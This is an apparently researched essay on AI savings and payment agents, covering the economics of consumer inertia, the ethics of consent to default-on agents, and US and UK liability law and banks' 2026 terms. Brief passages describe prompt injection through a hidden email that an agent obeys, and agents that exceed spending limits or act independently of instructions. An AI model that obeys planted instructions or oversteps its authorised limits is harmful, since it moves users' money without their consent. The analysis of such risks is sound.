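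Insurers also got around the rules by launching new policies. Coen, Gavazza and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Inaction*, studied 8 million enquiries on Britain's largest price comparison website for motor insurance between 2019 and 2023. After the ban, an insurer that cut the price of an existing policy to attract new customers had to cut it for that policy's existing customers too. A new policy has no existing customers, so the insurer can price it low without cutting the prices of its other policies. The third of insurers with the most existing customers increased the number of products they offered by 50%, while the rest hardly added any.

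Drivers who don't switch still pay 40% more than the cheapest price available to them. Some of the difference may pay for better cover or service, but Coen and colleagues see the extra products as a main reason it persists. They also found that insurers raised introductory prices for customers they expected to be passive later, including younger drivers and people out of work through illness. These customers lost a discount at the start in exchange for only partial protection from later price increases.

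Banks could copy the insurers by launching a new savings account with a good rate each year and paying poor rates on the old ones. An agent that checked every account on the market would protect its user from this, which is an advantage over regulating prices, but people without such an agent would not be protected.

### Who pays when cheap deposits leave

The invented bank from the earlier comparison of accounts earns 6% on a customer's $5,000 and pays the customer 0.1%. If an independent agent moves the money to a rival that pays 5%, the customer gains $245 and the bank loses $295. The rival keeps the remaining $50, assuming it also earns 6%. The agent has transferred money from the bank to its customer and a competitor without creating new wealth. The transfer may well be fair, but a government adding up the benefits of agents shouldn't count the $245 as a net gain.

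The bank can absorb the loss or try to pass it on. Suppose it has 100 such customers and 20 of them get an agent. The bank loses $5,900 a year, which it could recover by charging all 100 a $59 annual fee. The 20 would still be $186 ahead each, but the other 80 would pay $59 each and get nothing in return. Since people who use AI for their finances tend to be younger and richer, older and poorer customers would bear most of that cost. Competition would limit the fee, and shareholders or borrowers might bear some of the loss instead. Still, the potential cost to customers without an agent is a serious argument for agents that reach everyone, and a comparison confined to the agent's users would miss it.

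Banks could lose a great deal if sleepy depositors, who rarely reconsider where they keep their money, became more attentive. Deposit franchise value is what a bank gains from having customers who lend it money cheaply, and Egan and colleagues attribute 57% of it at the average bank to sleepy depositors. Banks with poor service benefit particularly from this inattention. There is little reason to regret their losses, which would probably be the largest.

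Egan and colleagues also find that sleepy depositors make banks safer, and estimate that these depositors significantly reduced the risk of bank failures during the turmoil of 2023. A bank that has lent money out for years can't repay all its depositors at once, and it normally doesn't have to because few of them are paying attention. AI agents would monitor banks all the time. Mills warns that widespread reliance on similar models could lead to herding. Thousands of agents might then withdraw money from the same bank at the same time, each to protect its user, and together they could cause the failure they were trying to avoid.

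A comparison of defaults at fixed prices leaves out how banks respond. Suppose that, once 60 or more of the bank's 100 customers have the savings agent, banks cut their best rates, and the gain to each customer it helps falls from £120 to £80. The total gain falls from £4,320 to £1,920 under opt-out and from £4,200 to £1,800 under active choice. The opt-in total could stay at £1,620, because 18 users may be too few for banks to react to. Opt-out still comes first, but it loses most of its lead over opt-in, and savers who were already finding the best rates on their own are now worse off too.

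### From a sleepy account to a sleepy agent

People can be as loyal to an AI agent as they were to a bank, even though McKinsey may be right that the agents themselves "won't care about brand loyalty". If people never reconsider which agent they use, inertia affects their choice of agent instead of their choice of bank. In the search-engine experiment described earlier, many of the people who kept Bing after a paid trial hadn't got round to switching back.

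Mills expects control of the AI that customers use, whether a phone's built-in assistant, a general-purpose app or a comparison site, to become a major source of market power. Consistent with this, McKinsey advises technology platforms to earn money from referrals, and banks to share part of the extra interest with customers to keep them from moving their balances. It also expects comparison sites to be among the early winners because they already know how to make money from commissions.

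Egan and colleagues describe banks with sleepy depositors as choosing between investing, by paying good rates to attract customers, and harvesting, by paying less to the customers they already have. An agent's provider would face the same choice. It could win users by finding them accounts that pay 5%, then gradually favour accounts that pay users 4% and pay the provider a referral fee. Users would still earn far more than the 0.1% they remembered from their old checking accounts.

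This could be harder to correct than ordinary inertia at a bank. An inattentive depositor who finally looks can compare two published interest rates, but an agent's user would have to check its choices against the whole market, which is the job they got the agent to do. A regulator could forbid providers to give long-standing users worse recommendations than new ones, as the FCA did with insurance prices. Judging by how insurers responded, a provider could then launch a new agent with excellent recommendations and leave its existing users with the old one.

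## When staying with a default counts as consent

An agent can make money for someone who never agreed to let it use their account, so a beneficial default may still lack their consent. Consent is an act that gives someone permission to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, adds that whoever consents also takes on an obligation not to interfere. A customer who lets a bank's agent move $5,000 into savings can complain that it chose a poor account, but not that it moved the money.

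| Kind of consent | What it involves | Example with a savings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The person says or signs something, or makes a direct gesture such as raising a hand | A customer presses a button to start the agent |
| Tacit | The person stays silent, knowing that others will take this as permission | A customer reads that the agent will start on Monday unless they object, and decides to let it |
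| Deemed | A rule or contract attributes consent to someone who did not express it | The bank's terms treat anyone who keeps using the app as having accepted the agent |
| Hypothetical | The person has not consented but supposedly would have | The bank reasons that nobody would turn down extra interest |

A person gives both express and tacit consent by their own act, even if tacit consent only involves keeping quiet on purpose. With deemed and hypothetical consent, someone else attributes agreement to the person.

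In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons accepts hypothetical consent as consent only where people would have agreed but were unable to, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim. Otherwise, claiming that people would have agreed amounts to claiming that the arrangement is a good one. A bank can ask a customer who has a phone, so on this view the customer's hypothetical agreement doesn't count as consent.

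### Going along with something and authorising it

Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, autonomous authorisation, a patient intentionally authorises a treatment that they largely understand, while largely free from other people's control. The second, effective consent, only requires that the hospital follow the rules.

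A person can authorise something without giving effective consent, and vice versa. Faden and Beauchamp describe a 19-year-old who, after years of thought, gives a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the legal age for consent to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent is not legally effective. A customer who ticks a box below terms they haven't read is in the opposite position, since the bank has followed its rules but the customer has little idea what they are authorising.

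Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish authorising from assenting. A patient who simply does what the doctor orders has not given permission for anything, just as a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not. A person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for its results. A customer who authorised an agent to buy shares is therefore partly to blame for an ordinary loss, while one who merely never objected is much harder to blame.

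### The argument that silence authorises an agent

A bank that switches on an agent for everyone could defend itself as follows.

1. The bank told the customer that the agent would start unless they objected.
2. The customer understood this.
3. The customer could easily have refused.
4. By staying silent, the customer expressed a decision to let the agent act.

The bank concludes that the customer consented.

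Silence sometimes counts as consent. In an example from Simmons, the chair of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have tacitly consented and are now obliged to come on Tuesday.

Simmons counts silence as consent only if people know their consent is in question, know how and by when to object, and have a reasonable time to do so. Objecting must also be fairly easy and must not seriously harm them. If the chair of a meeting accepted objections only from members who could do a perfect back handspring, the members' silence would not count as consent. But a member who keeps quiet because the chair makes them nervous has still consented.

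Wealthfront came fairly close to this standard when it gave clients two weeks to opt out of its risk-parity fund, at least for the clients who read the notice. The invented app does worse because its customers can turn the agent off at any time but have no deadline for deciding, so their silence never counts as consent.

### Did the customer know and understand?

A bank can prove that it sent a notice, but not that the customer read and understood it. Philosophers have debated whether failing to opt out counts as consent mostly in connection with organ donation, because several countries treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that people who don't opt out have actually consented if certain conditions are met, including that the government has clearly communicated what silence will mean.

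MacKay, in *Opt-out and consent*, replies that communicating the rule is not enough, because people must also understand it. In a survey MacKay cites, only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation. In the opt-out countries, the figure ranged from 19% in Austria to 36% in Italy. MacKay imagines Peter, an Austrian who saw the government's advertisements but didn't pay enough attention to realise that he was a registered donor. After an accident leaves Peter brain-dead, surgeons lawfully remove his organs. Saunders had argued that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but MacKay points out that this only settles whether the surgeons broke the law. Peter could not have authorised the removal of his organs without knowing it.

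Requiring everyone to press a button would not necessarily make their consent informed. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, notes that express consent can be uninformed, as when people accept website cookies without reading about them, and that tacit consent can be informed. Critics of opt-out systems often compare them with a required choice that comes with a public education campaign. Saunders considers this comparison unfair because an opt-out system could have the same campaign. Customers who stayed silent after their bank clearly explained its AI agent might be better informed than customers who tapped "yes" to get to their balance.

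Even customers who read the terms carefully consent to less than a bank might assume. O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, explains that people consent to an act under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies or the act causes. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were right, even though organs are made of tissue. Similarly, a customer who agrees to let an agent "move spare cash into savings" has not necessarily agreed to pay an overdraft charge when the agent misjudges their bills, even if the bank knows that this sometimes happens.

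### Could the customer easily refuse?

Simmons asks only that the means of objecting be reasonable, and a bank can meet that condition by putting an off switch on the first screen of its app. Customers may still need some effort to decide whether to press it, as Roshan's employees did, but the board members in Simmons's example also had to check whether they were free on Tuesday before they could decide whether to object.

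Staying with a default doesn't count as consent if customers don't know how to refuse. It also doesn't count if they would lose something important by refusing, for example if the bank closes the accounts of people who turn the agent off.

### Customers who would keep either default

The claim that silence expresses a decision is the hardest to defend. In the earlier example of 100 customers, 88 had the savings agent under opt-out and 18 under opt-in. So 70 of the 88 would have gone without the agent if the bank had used opt-in, and they would have been silent either way. If their silence means yes under opt-out, it should mean no under opt-in, even though their needs and their opinion of the agent are the same in both cases.

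Roshan's lottery produced this pattern among real employees. Nearly all of those who saved by default without a match would probably have saved nothing if the lottery had made not saving their default.

Some people who would keep either default may still have made a decision. A board member who is free on Tuesday and Thursday consents to a Tuesday meeting if the chair proposes one, and would also have consented to Thursday. Similarly, a customer who finds both arrangements acceptable can sensibly keep the default. People's tendency to keep whichever default they are given therefore doesn't show that nobody consented, but it does mean a bank can't infer a decision from silence alone.

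### Does telling people about a default weaken it?

If defaults worked only on people who hadn't noticed them, disclosure would help a great deal. Customers who didn't want the agent would opt out, and the bank could treat the silence of the rest as better evidence of consent. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested that such techniques "work best in the dark", and several experiments have tested this.

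In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The form had answers already selected, which randomly favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Some people learned about these defaults before they started and others only after they had finished. Everyone also learned that other participants had the opposite default, so they had little reason to take theirs as advice. They then completed a second form with nothing selected.

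| When people made their choices | Chose comfort, with the comfort default | Chose comfort, with the life-prolonging default |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| After learning about it in advance | 50.7% | 41.2% |
| On the blank second form, after learning about it late | 47.3% | 36.3% |

These figures are averages over five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Knowing about the default reduced the gap from about 17 percentage points to 10. People who learned about the default late leaned towards whichever answer the experimenters had first given them, even on the blank form.

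The defaults had no clear effect on people's overall goal. More than three-quarters preferred comfort to a longer life whichever form they received, probably because they already had firm opinions. However, Loewenstein and colleagues note that defaults changed overall goals in a study of seriously ill patients completing real directives. A bank customer may likewise have firm views about letting software move their money, but hardly any about whether it should ask permission above $200 or above $2,000. The customer's silence about the threshold would then be weaker evidence of what they want, even after a clear disclosure.

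In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much of it they would contribute to a climate fund. In a working paper, Bruns and colleagues report that students gave €1.67 on average with no default and €3.24 with a default of €8. The average was €2.49 when a message also warned students that the default might influence them, €2.92 when it explained that the aim was to encourage larger contributions, and €2.85 when it did both.

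None of the messages made a statistically significant difference to the default's effect. But each group had only about 40 students, so the experiment can't rule out that the warning about influence removed the effect entirely.

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed these and later experiments and found that disclosure hardly ever weakened a default. In one exception, the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure, so some defaults may have survived because people didn't understand it. Most of the choices were also hypothetical or involved very little money, and people might resist a default more if it affected their savings.

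The experiments help a bank answer the charge that defaults work only by deception. They give less support to the claim that people who keep a disclosed default have decided to keep it. Loewenstein's participants knew that their default answers had been selected at random, and the defaults still affected their choices on average.

### Is consent only an outward act?

Saunders considers consent an act, not a mental attitude, so a person's private thoughts don't affect whether they have consented. This view has some merit. Someone who signs a contract while hoping never to have to honour it has still signed, and nobody could rely on an agreement if a private reservation could cancel it.

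Simmons agrees that people can consent insincerely, but not that they can consent unintentionally. This seems right. A customer who knowingly lets the deadline pass has consented to the agent even if they dislike it, but a customer who never saw the notice hasn't consented, even if they would have liked the agent.

De Wispelaere (2011), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, proposes a weaker standard, that acts of consent should at least tend to match what people want, perhaps more than half the time. In the 100-customer example, the bank's opt-out agent would meet this standard if people want the agent whenever they gain from it, because 60 of the 88 customers who keep it (68%) gain. But 60% of all the customers gain from the agent, so the bank learns very little from their silence. If the agent suited only 40 customers, 82 would keep it and 49% of those would gain, just short of the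 standard. Whether the bank meets the standard therefore depends mostly on how good its agent is, and very little on what the customers do.

The best reason to judge consent by outward acts is that people can't read each other's minds. This reason is weaker for a bank, which can often see whether a customer has opened its notice and which itself decided what silence would mean. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) proposes replacing autonomous authorisation in clinical research with a test of whether the transaction is fair. Under that test too, a bank would struggle to justify relying on the silence of customers it knows have not read the notice.

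### Can a good default do without consent?

*Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, by Saunders, defends opt-out donation in another way, without requiring anyone's actual consent. It uses the philosopher David Estlund's idea that a refusal may have no force if it is wrong to refuse. For example, someone whose flatmate never lets them play the radio may sometimes play it anyway. Donating organs after death can save lives with little or no burden on the donor, so Saunders thinks most people have a duty to agree to it, and surgeons may treat those who haven't objected as if they had agreed. People can still opt out, even for bad reasons, because they have rights over their own bodies.

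This argument is controversial even for organ donation. *Normative consent and presumed consent for organ donation* objects that the moral principle behind it would create a duty to donate in almost every case. The argument fits savings poorly, because a customer who leaves $5,000 in a checking account wrongs nobody.

The philosopher Michael Gill argues, as MacKay explains, that an opt-out system for organ donation respects people's wishes because most people want to donate, so it makes fewer mistakes than an opt-in system. But Gill applies this argument only to people who are brain-dead, and accepts that others need explicit permission to interfere with the body of anyone still able to decide. MacKay thinks governments should also ask people about donation in advance, because asking is affordable, the question is likely to arise and many people care about the answer. All three reasons apply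 to a bank that wants to manage its customers' spare cash.

Customers gave the bank permission to hold their money when they opened the account and deposited it. Moving the money elsewhere is a further act and needs further permission. This is so even if customers haven't agreed to leave their money idle at 0.1% either, as a defender of the savings agent could reply.

A bank could instead drop the claim about consent and argue that its agent benefits customers. This can be reasonable. Few customers would mind, for example, if a bank briefly held up a suspicious payment without asking them first. But the bank would then need evidence of the benefit, such as the randomised trial described earlier, and it could hardly tell customers who lost money that they had accepted the risk.

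### Consent that has to last for years

A mandate for an AI agent may run for years and cover decisions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a patient who agrees to an operation usually knows roughly when it will be over. Mills expects that as people let an AI do more, questions about its accuracy will give way to harder ones about consent, accountability and redress.

Customers don't need to approve every act in advance. Faden and Beauchamp hold that people can authorise someone broadly, within general guidelines. Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, argue that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. A form that listed everything an agent might do would be so long that most people would sign it unread.

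Even a broad mandate has limits, and they depend on more than its wording. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep spare cash "wherever it earns the most". Taken literally, this covers a savings account, a bond fund and a loan to a stranger. The customer was probably thinking of savings accounts, and O'Neill's point about tissue and organs suggests that the consent doesn't extend much further. An act that the customer could not have foreseen needs new permission, even if the wording covers it.

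The power to withdraw consent matters more as the mandate gets broader, because the customer is making fewer of the decisions. O'Neill recommends giving people a manageable amount of information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to take back their consent. They can then check for themselves that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. Customers can use the power to withdraw only if they remember that the agent exists, know how to stop it and can do so in time. Stopping an agent tomorrow won't undo a share sale it made today, just as a patient can't withdraw consent to an operation that has already happened.

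Silence is stronger evidence of consent once a person has made an express choice. Someone who subscribes to a newspaper remains a subscriber until they cancel, because they agreed to that at the start. The customers of the invented app made no such agreement.

### Four customers

The bank can claim only deemed consent from most customers who received the agent in an app update. Some will have read the notice, understood it and decided to let the agent run, which is tacit consent. The bank could find out who they are by asking every customer after the first month whether they want to keep the agent running. Those who said yes would then have given express consent.

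Suppose that a customer who never opened the notice is £200 richer after a year. They would probably have said yes if the bank had asked, but that is at most hypothetical consent. The gain can't turn their silence into consent, because whether someone consented can't depend on what happened afterwards. They would have been just as silent if the agent had misjudged their bills and run up £200 in overdraft charges. They may have little to complain about, but that is because the agent benefited them, not because they had consented. If they discover the money and choose to keep the agent, they give express consent from that day on.

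A customer who signed a broad mandate years ago gave express consent, which may still hold even though the agent now runs on a different model. People who hire a firm of accountants expect its staff to change, and a customer might reasonably expect the same of an agent's software. The old mandate probably covers a new model that does the same job within the same limits, but probably not one that sets aside much less money for bills or buys funds the old one never bought. The bank should ask again about any change that might have led a sensible customer to refuse at the start. If it relies on silence instead, the customer's consent to the change is only deemed.

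The last customer has told the agent never to ask for permission again. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient can autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about their treatment, so this instruction can also be genuine express consent. The consent is stronger if the customer has watched the agent work for a while, and weaker if they chose the setting just to get rid of a pop-up. The customer can still expect reports on what the agent does and an easy way to change their mind. If the bank had selected the setting in advance and the customer had never looked at it, it would only be deemed consent.

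## Who authorised the payment: law, bank terms and revocation

Most customers who keep the agent in the invented app have given only deemed consent, meaning that their silence is treated as agreement. Philosophers may not accept this as real consent, but a law or contract can still make it binding. Lawmakers have allowed deemed consent in some settings and forbidden it in others, depending largely on what would otherwise happen to people who stay silent and who profits from their silence.

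### When silence counts in law

US pension law can treat a worker's silence as an investment decision. Employers who chose an investment for enrolled workers used to risk a lawsuit if it lost money. Under the Pension Protection Act of 2006, a worker who made no choice is treated as having controlled the investment if the money went into a "qualified default investment alternative". The employer is then not liable for losses that result from using that investment.

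The Department of Labor attached conditions to this protection in 2007. Savers must have had a chance to choose their own investments. The employer must generally notify them at least 30 days before the first investment, and again before each new year of the plan. They must be able to move their money at least once every three months. For the first 90 days, they can leave the fund without a special charge. Target-date funds can qualify, but a money market fund like the one at Madrian and Shea's company qualifies only for the first 120 days. The employer is still responsible for choosing and monitoring the fund with care, even though the law treats the saver as having made the decision.

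European data law takes the opposite approach. In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online prize draw with a pre-ticked box that allowed an advertising firm to track entrants' browsing through cookies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether an entrant had agreed or hadn't noticed the box.

Article 22 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive applies a similar rule to extra charges. A trader needs the customer's express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main purchase. If an online shop ticks the box for gift wrapping and the customer doesn't untick it, the customer can claim back the charge for it.

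These rules differ because refusing has different consequences. A pension contribution needs an investment, so the law can't simply treat silence as a refusal to invest. Someone who never agrees to cookies or gift wrapping loses nothing important, while the company that ticked the box for them stands to profit. The pension rule works best when whoever picks the fund doesn't stand to profit from the choice, but Pool and colleagues found that the providers who advise employers sometimes do.

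The savings agent is closer to the gift wrapping, since a silent customer's cash can stay in checking. But Article 22 would do little about the agent's main cost, because a bank that pays 3.3% when a rival pays 5% hasn't charged the customer anything extra. The article is a better fit for an agent with a $3 monthly subscription that the provider ticked in advance. Even then it might not apply, because the directive originally excluded financial services, and an amendment that took effect in June 2026 extends only parts of it to financial services sold at a distance.

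Courts have also limited how far a bank can rely on silence to change a contract. Postbank, a German bank, had a clause that treated customers as having agreed to new terms if they didn't object within two months. Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck it down in 2021, partly because it was so broad that the bank could have used it to rewrite the whole agreement.

### How Regulation E decides who pays

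Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, usually determines whether the customer or the bank bears the loss when money leaves a US consumer's account electronically. One can apply it by asking four questions in order.

1. **Does the regulation cover the transfer?** It covers most card payments and electronic transfers from personal accounts. It leaves out business accounts, most purchases of shares through a broker, and automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank under an agreement with the customer.
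2. **Who started it, and with what authority?** A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.
3. **Did the customer give that person access?** If the customer handed over a card, password or other means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.
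4. **How quickly did the customer report an unauthorised transfer?** After losing a card or password, a customer who reports it within two business days of finding out loses at most $50. Waiting longer can cost up to $500. Someone who leaves an unauthorised transfer unreported for more than 60 days after it appears on a statement can lose everything taken from then on.

The exception in the third question matters most for AI agents. The regulation's official commentary applies it to a relative or co-worker who exceeds their authority. Suppose a man gives his brother a debit card to withdraw $50, and the brother withdraws $500. The man bears the whole loss. If he then tells the bank that his brother may no longer use the card, the bank bears the loss from any later withdrawal, but telling only the brother isn't enough. The man chose his brother and knows what they agreed, while the bank sees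 only a valid card and can't block the brother until someone tells it to.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her bank login and tells it to pay her electricity bill, up to $200. The agent misreads the bill and pays $2,000. Regulation E refers to a "person", which includes a company but not software. So either the customer made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool, or the company behind the agent made it, using access she had given it. She would probably bear the loss in both cases. She could still ask the electricity company for a refund or make a claim against the agent's provider, but the regulation wouldn't oblige her bank to help.

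No regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has given access to, according to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid (Colliander, 2026).

| What happens to the customer's money | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent follows its instructions but makes a poor purchase | The customer |
| The agent pays $2,000 despite a $200 limit | The customer |
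| The agent pays after the customer has disconnected it but before she tells the bank | The customer |
| The agent pays after the bank has heard that it may no longer do so | The bank |
| A thief steals her login from the agent's provider and uses it | The bank, apart from the $50 or so that the customer can owe |
| A criminal hides instructions in an email, and the agent obeys them | Unclear |

The hidden email is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI mistakes for a genuine instruction. The customer could argue that the criminal started the transfer without being given access. The bank could reply that the agent started it, using access she had granted. The customer's argument seems fairer, because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained her card or password by fraud. But here the criminal never had her password and only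 influenced the software that did.

The 1978 Act voids any agreement by which a consumer waives the rights it grants, so if a thief's transfer is unauthorised under the Act, the bank's terms can't make the customer pay by calling it authorised. The Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's liability, even if they wrote their PIN on the card.

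These rules mostly don't cover the invented app's agent, because it moves money between accounts at one bank. Regulation E largely excludes such transfers if the app's terms count as an agreement with the customer. A customer who loses money to an overdraft charge would have to rely on other law or on the bank's goodwill.

### The same mistake in Britain

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies consenting, a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, less at most £35, by the end of the next business day.

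That sounds better for the customer whose agent paid ten times too much, since she consented only to a payment of up to 200. But British customers lose the protection if they fail to keep their login details safe through gross negligence, and a bank could argue that giving those details to an AI agent was grossly negligent. It could also argue that she had agreed to treat any payment made with her password as her own.

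Customers are in a stronger position if the agent's provider has the FCA's permission to initiate payments. Such a provider connects to the bank openly. If it makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The bank then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was at fault.

### Banks rewrite their terms

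Between late October and late November 2026, several US banks told customers that outside agents were the customer's responsibility, without waiting for a court to decide how the old rules apply. The table combines Colliander's account with The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Both draw on reporting by Wired.

| Bank | When | Position on outside AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details; customers who let an AI in anyway accept all losses, including from unintended actions |
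| Bank of America | 27 October | Warned customers not to give agents their login details |
| Citi | Mid-November | Treats an agent's transactions as approved by the customer, who bears the loss even if the tool leaks the login or someone hacks it |
| PNC | Mid-November | Restricts transfers and payments by agents it hasn't authorised |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and makes the customer responsible for ending its access |

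Wells Fargo's terms are unusually detailed. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section under which an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank states it does not monitor or review what agents do, even when an agent acts on manipulated inputs. Its definition of an agent also covers software that isn't autonomous, so Faisal suggests it could include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

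The terms may change little when an agent that the customer gave access to makes a mistake, because Regulation E probably leaves those losses with the customer already. They matter more when a third party is responsible for the payment. Citi's clause on hacked tools seems to cover transfers by the thief in the earlier table, which the Act would treat as unauthorised. Both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows, so a customer whose money is stolen this way may still have a right to a refund. But a customer who reads "AT YOUR OWN RISK" in Wells Fargo's terms may never ask for one.

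Wells Fargo also brought the terms into force without asking customers to agree to them. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that they didn't need to do anything, and that the new agreement would apply if they kept using online banking after 24 November. A customer who did so without opening the notice is therefore deemed to have accepted the terms, including the one that treats whatever their agent does as authorised. The only way to refuse is to give up online banking, which is a lot to ask of anyone who objects to one section. The bank is stricter about sharing data with an outside company. Under its *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, the customer agrees to the sharing by selecting "Connect".

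### Proving that an agent has been switched off

The most disputed part of Wells Fargo's terms covers revocation, the withdrawal of an agent's authority. According to Faisal, customers must revoke that authority "properly and timely", keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible for the agent until the bank is told that the agent's authority has ended. Colliander cites American Banker, the trade newspaper that first reported the terms, for the view that Wells Fargo is the first bank to tie a customer's liability to proof of revocation.

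The bank already had a similar rule for people. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as a relative who helps with the bills. The delegate's transactions count as authorised, including any the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer tells the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. The customer is also solely responsible for supervising the delegate.

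A human delegate is much easier to remove than an outside agent, though. Each delegate has a separate username and password, so the bank knows whose access to end when the customer removes one. The bank's own tools can also limit some delegates to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can give and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when this happens.

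Suppose a customer disconnects an agent in the agent's own app on Monday, but a fault lets it pay $300 on Wednesday. On Friday she calls her bank to say that the agent may no longer make transfers, and on Saturday it pays another $300. Under Regulation E, she would probably bear the loss of the first $300 and the bank would bear the loss of the second. A screenshot of Monday's disconnection might help her against the agent's provider, but it wouldn't change the bank's liability, which depends on Friday's call. A customer who disconnects an agent is therefore safer if she also tells the bank at once, notes the time and changes her password.

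If Wells Fargo refused to refund Saturday's payment because she had no screenshot, it would be demanding more than the regulation requires. The customer has to give notice, which she can do by phone, and the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what would happen if a customer could show that she had told the agent to stop and it continued anyway. Under the regulation's wording, the answer should depend on whether she had also told the bank.

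### The banks' reasons and the case for customers

Banks struggle to tell who is using an account. Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, describes agents that log in with a customer's details, ring call centres and sometimes appear to act independently of the customer's instructions. One bank executive told her it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account without permission. Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said it hadn't seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* trace the difficulty to fraud checks that banks designed for humans, not for software that holds the customer's password.

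It also seems unfair to make a bank pay for a mistake by software it didn't choose, build or inspect. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for these accidents too. Developers can test an agent and correct its faults, which neither the bank nor the customer can do. But the terms are a contract between the bank and the customer, so they can shift a loss from one to the other without making the developer pay.

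Besides their security concerns, banks have commercial reasons to discourage customers from using outside agents, which threaten the banks' cheap deposits and compete with the agents they are building themselves. Colliander cites a TechCrunch report that Citi's new terms don't apply to its own agents. This exemption is defensible because Citi can test and control those agents, but it makes an independent agent look like the riskier choice even when it would earn the customer more.

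The case for customers rests on what they can realistically supervise. Kacy Kim, who teaches marketing at Bryant University, told Wired that consumers approve goals, not every click. A contract that treats each click as the customer's own decision attributes to them many decisions they never considered. Customers are also poorly placed to detect prompt injection, which deceives the agent when they aren't watching. *The Next Wave Arrives Factsheet* (2025), from FinRegLab, a US research centre on financial technology, warns that the usual ways of resolving payment errors may apply unevenly to agents, leaving consumers with more of the losses.

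A bank could address much of its concern by giving each agent a separate login, as Wells Fargo does for human delegates. The bank could then identify the agent's transactions, limit its spending and end its access when the customer asked. Wells Fargo's terms already let it require customers to register their agents. If it did so and let customers switch agents off, it would have its own record of revocation and little reason to demand one from the customer. Madison Mills reports that most banks are instead allowing read-only access or moving towards it. This prevents an agent from making a bad payment, but also from doing much of what its user wanted it for.

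PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access to their accounts. Lawyers also expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. These questions could take years to settle. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and has customers waive class actions, so its customers would have few chances to get a court to rule on a $300 payment.

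### What a signed mandate proves

Many of these disputes depend on what the customer told the agent to do, and payment companies are developing ways to record it. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for agents, shops and payment companies. In AP2, a mandate is a digital document, digitally signed by the customer, that records what they have authorised.

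To sign a mandate, the customer's device combines its text with a secret key to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that secret key and that nobody has since changed the text. If someone changed a $120 limit to $1,200, the check would fail.

In AP2's first version, the customer can sign two main kinds of mandate. If the customer is present, they sign a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. If the agent will shop later on its own, they sign an intent mandate in advance. For example, if a customer asks for running shoes under $120, the agent writes its understanding of the request in the intent mandate, with details such as which shops it may use and when the mandate expires, and the customer confirms it. A further mandate, for the card network and the bank, records that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

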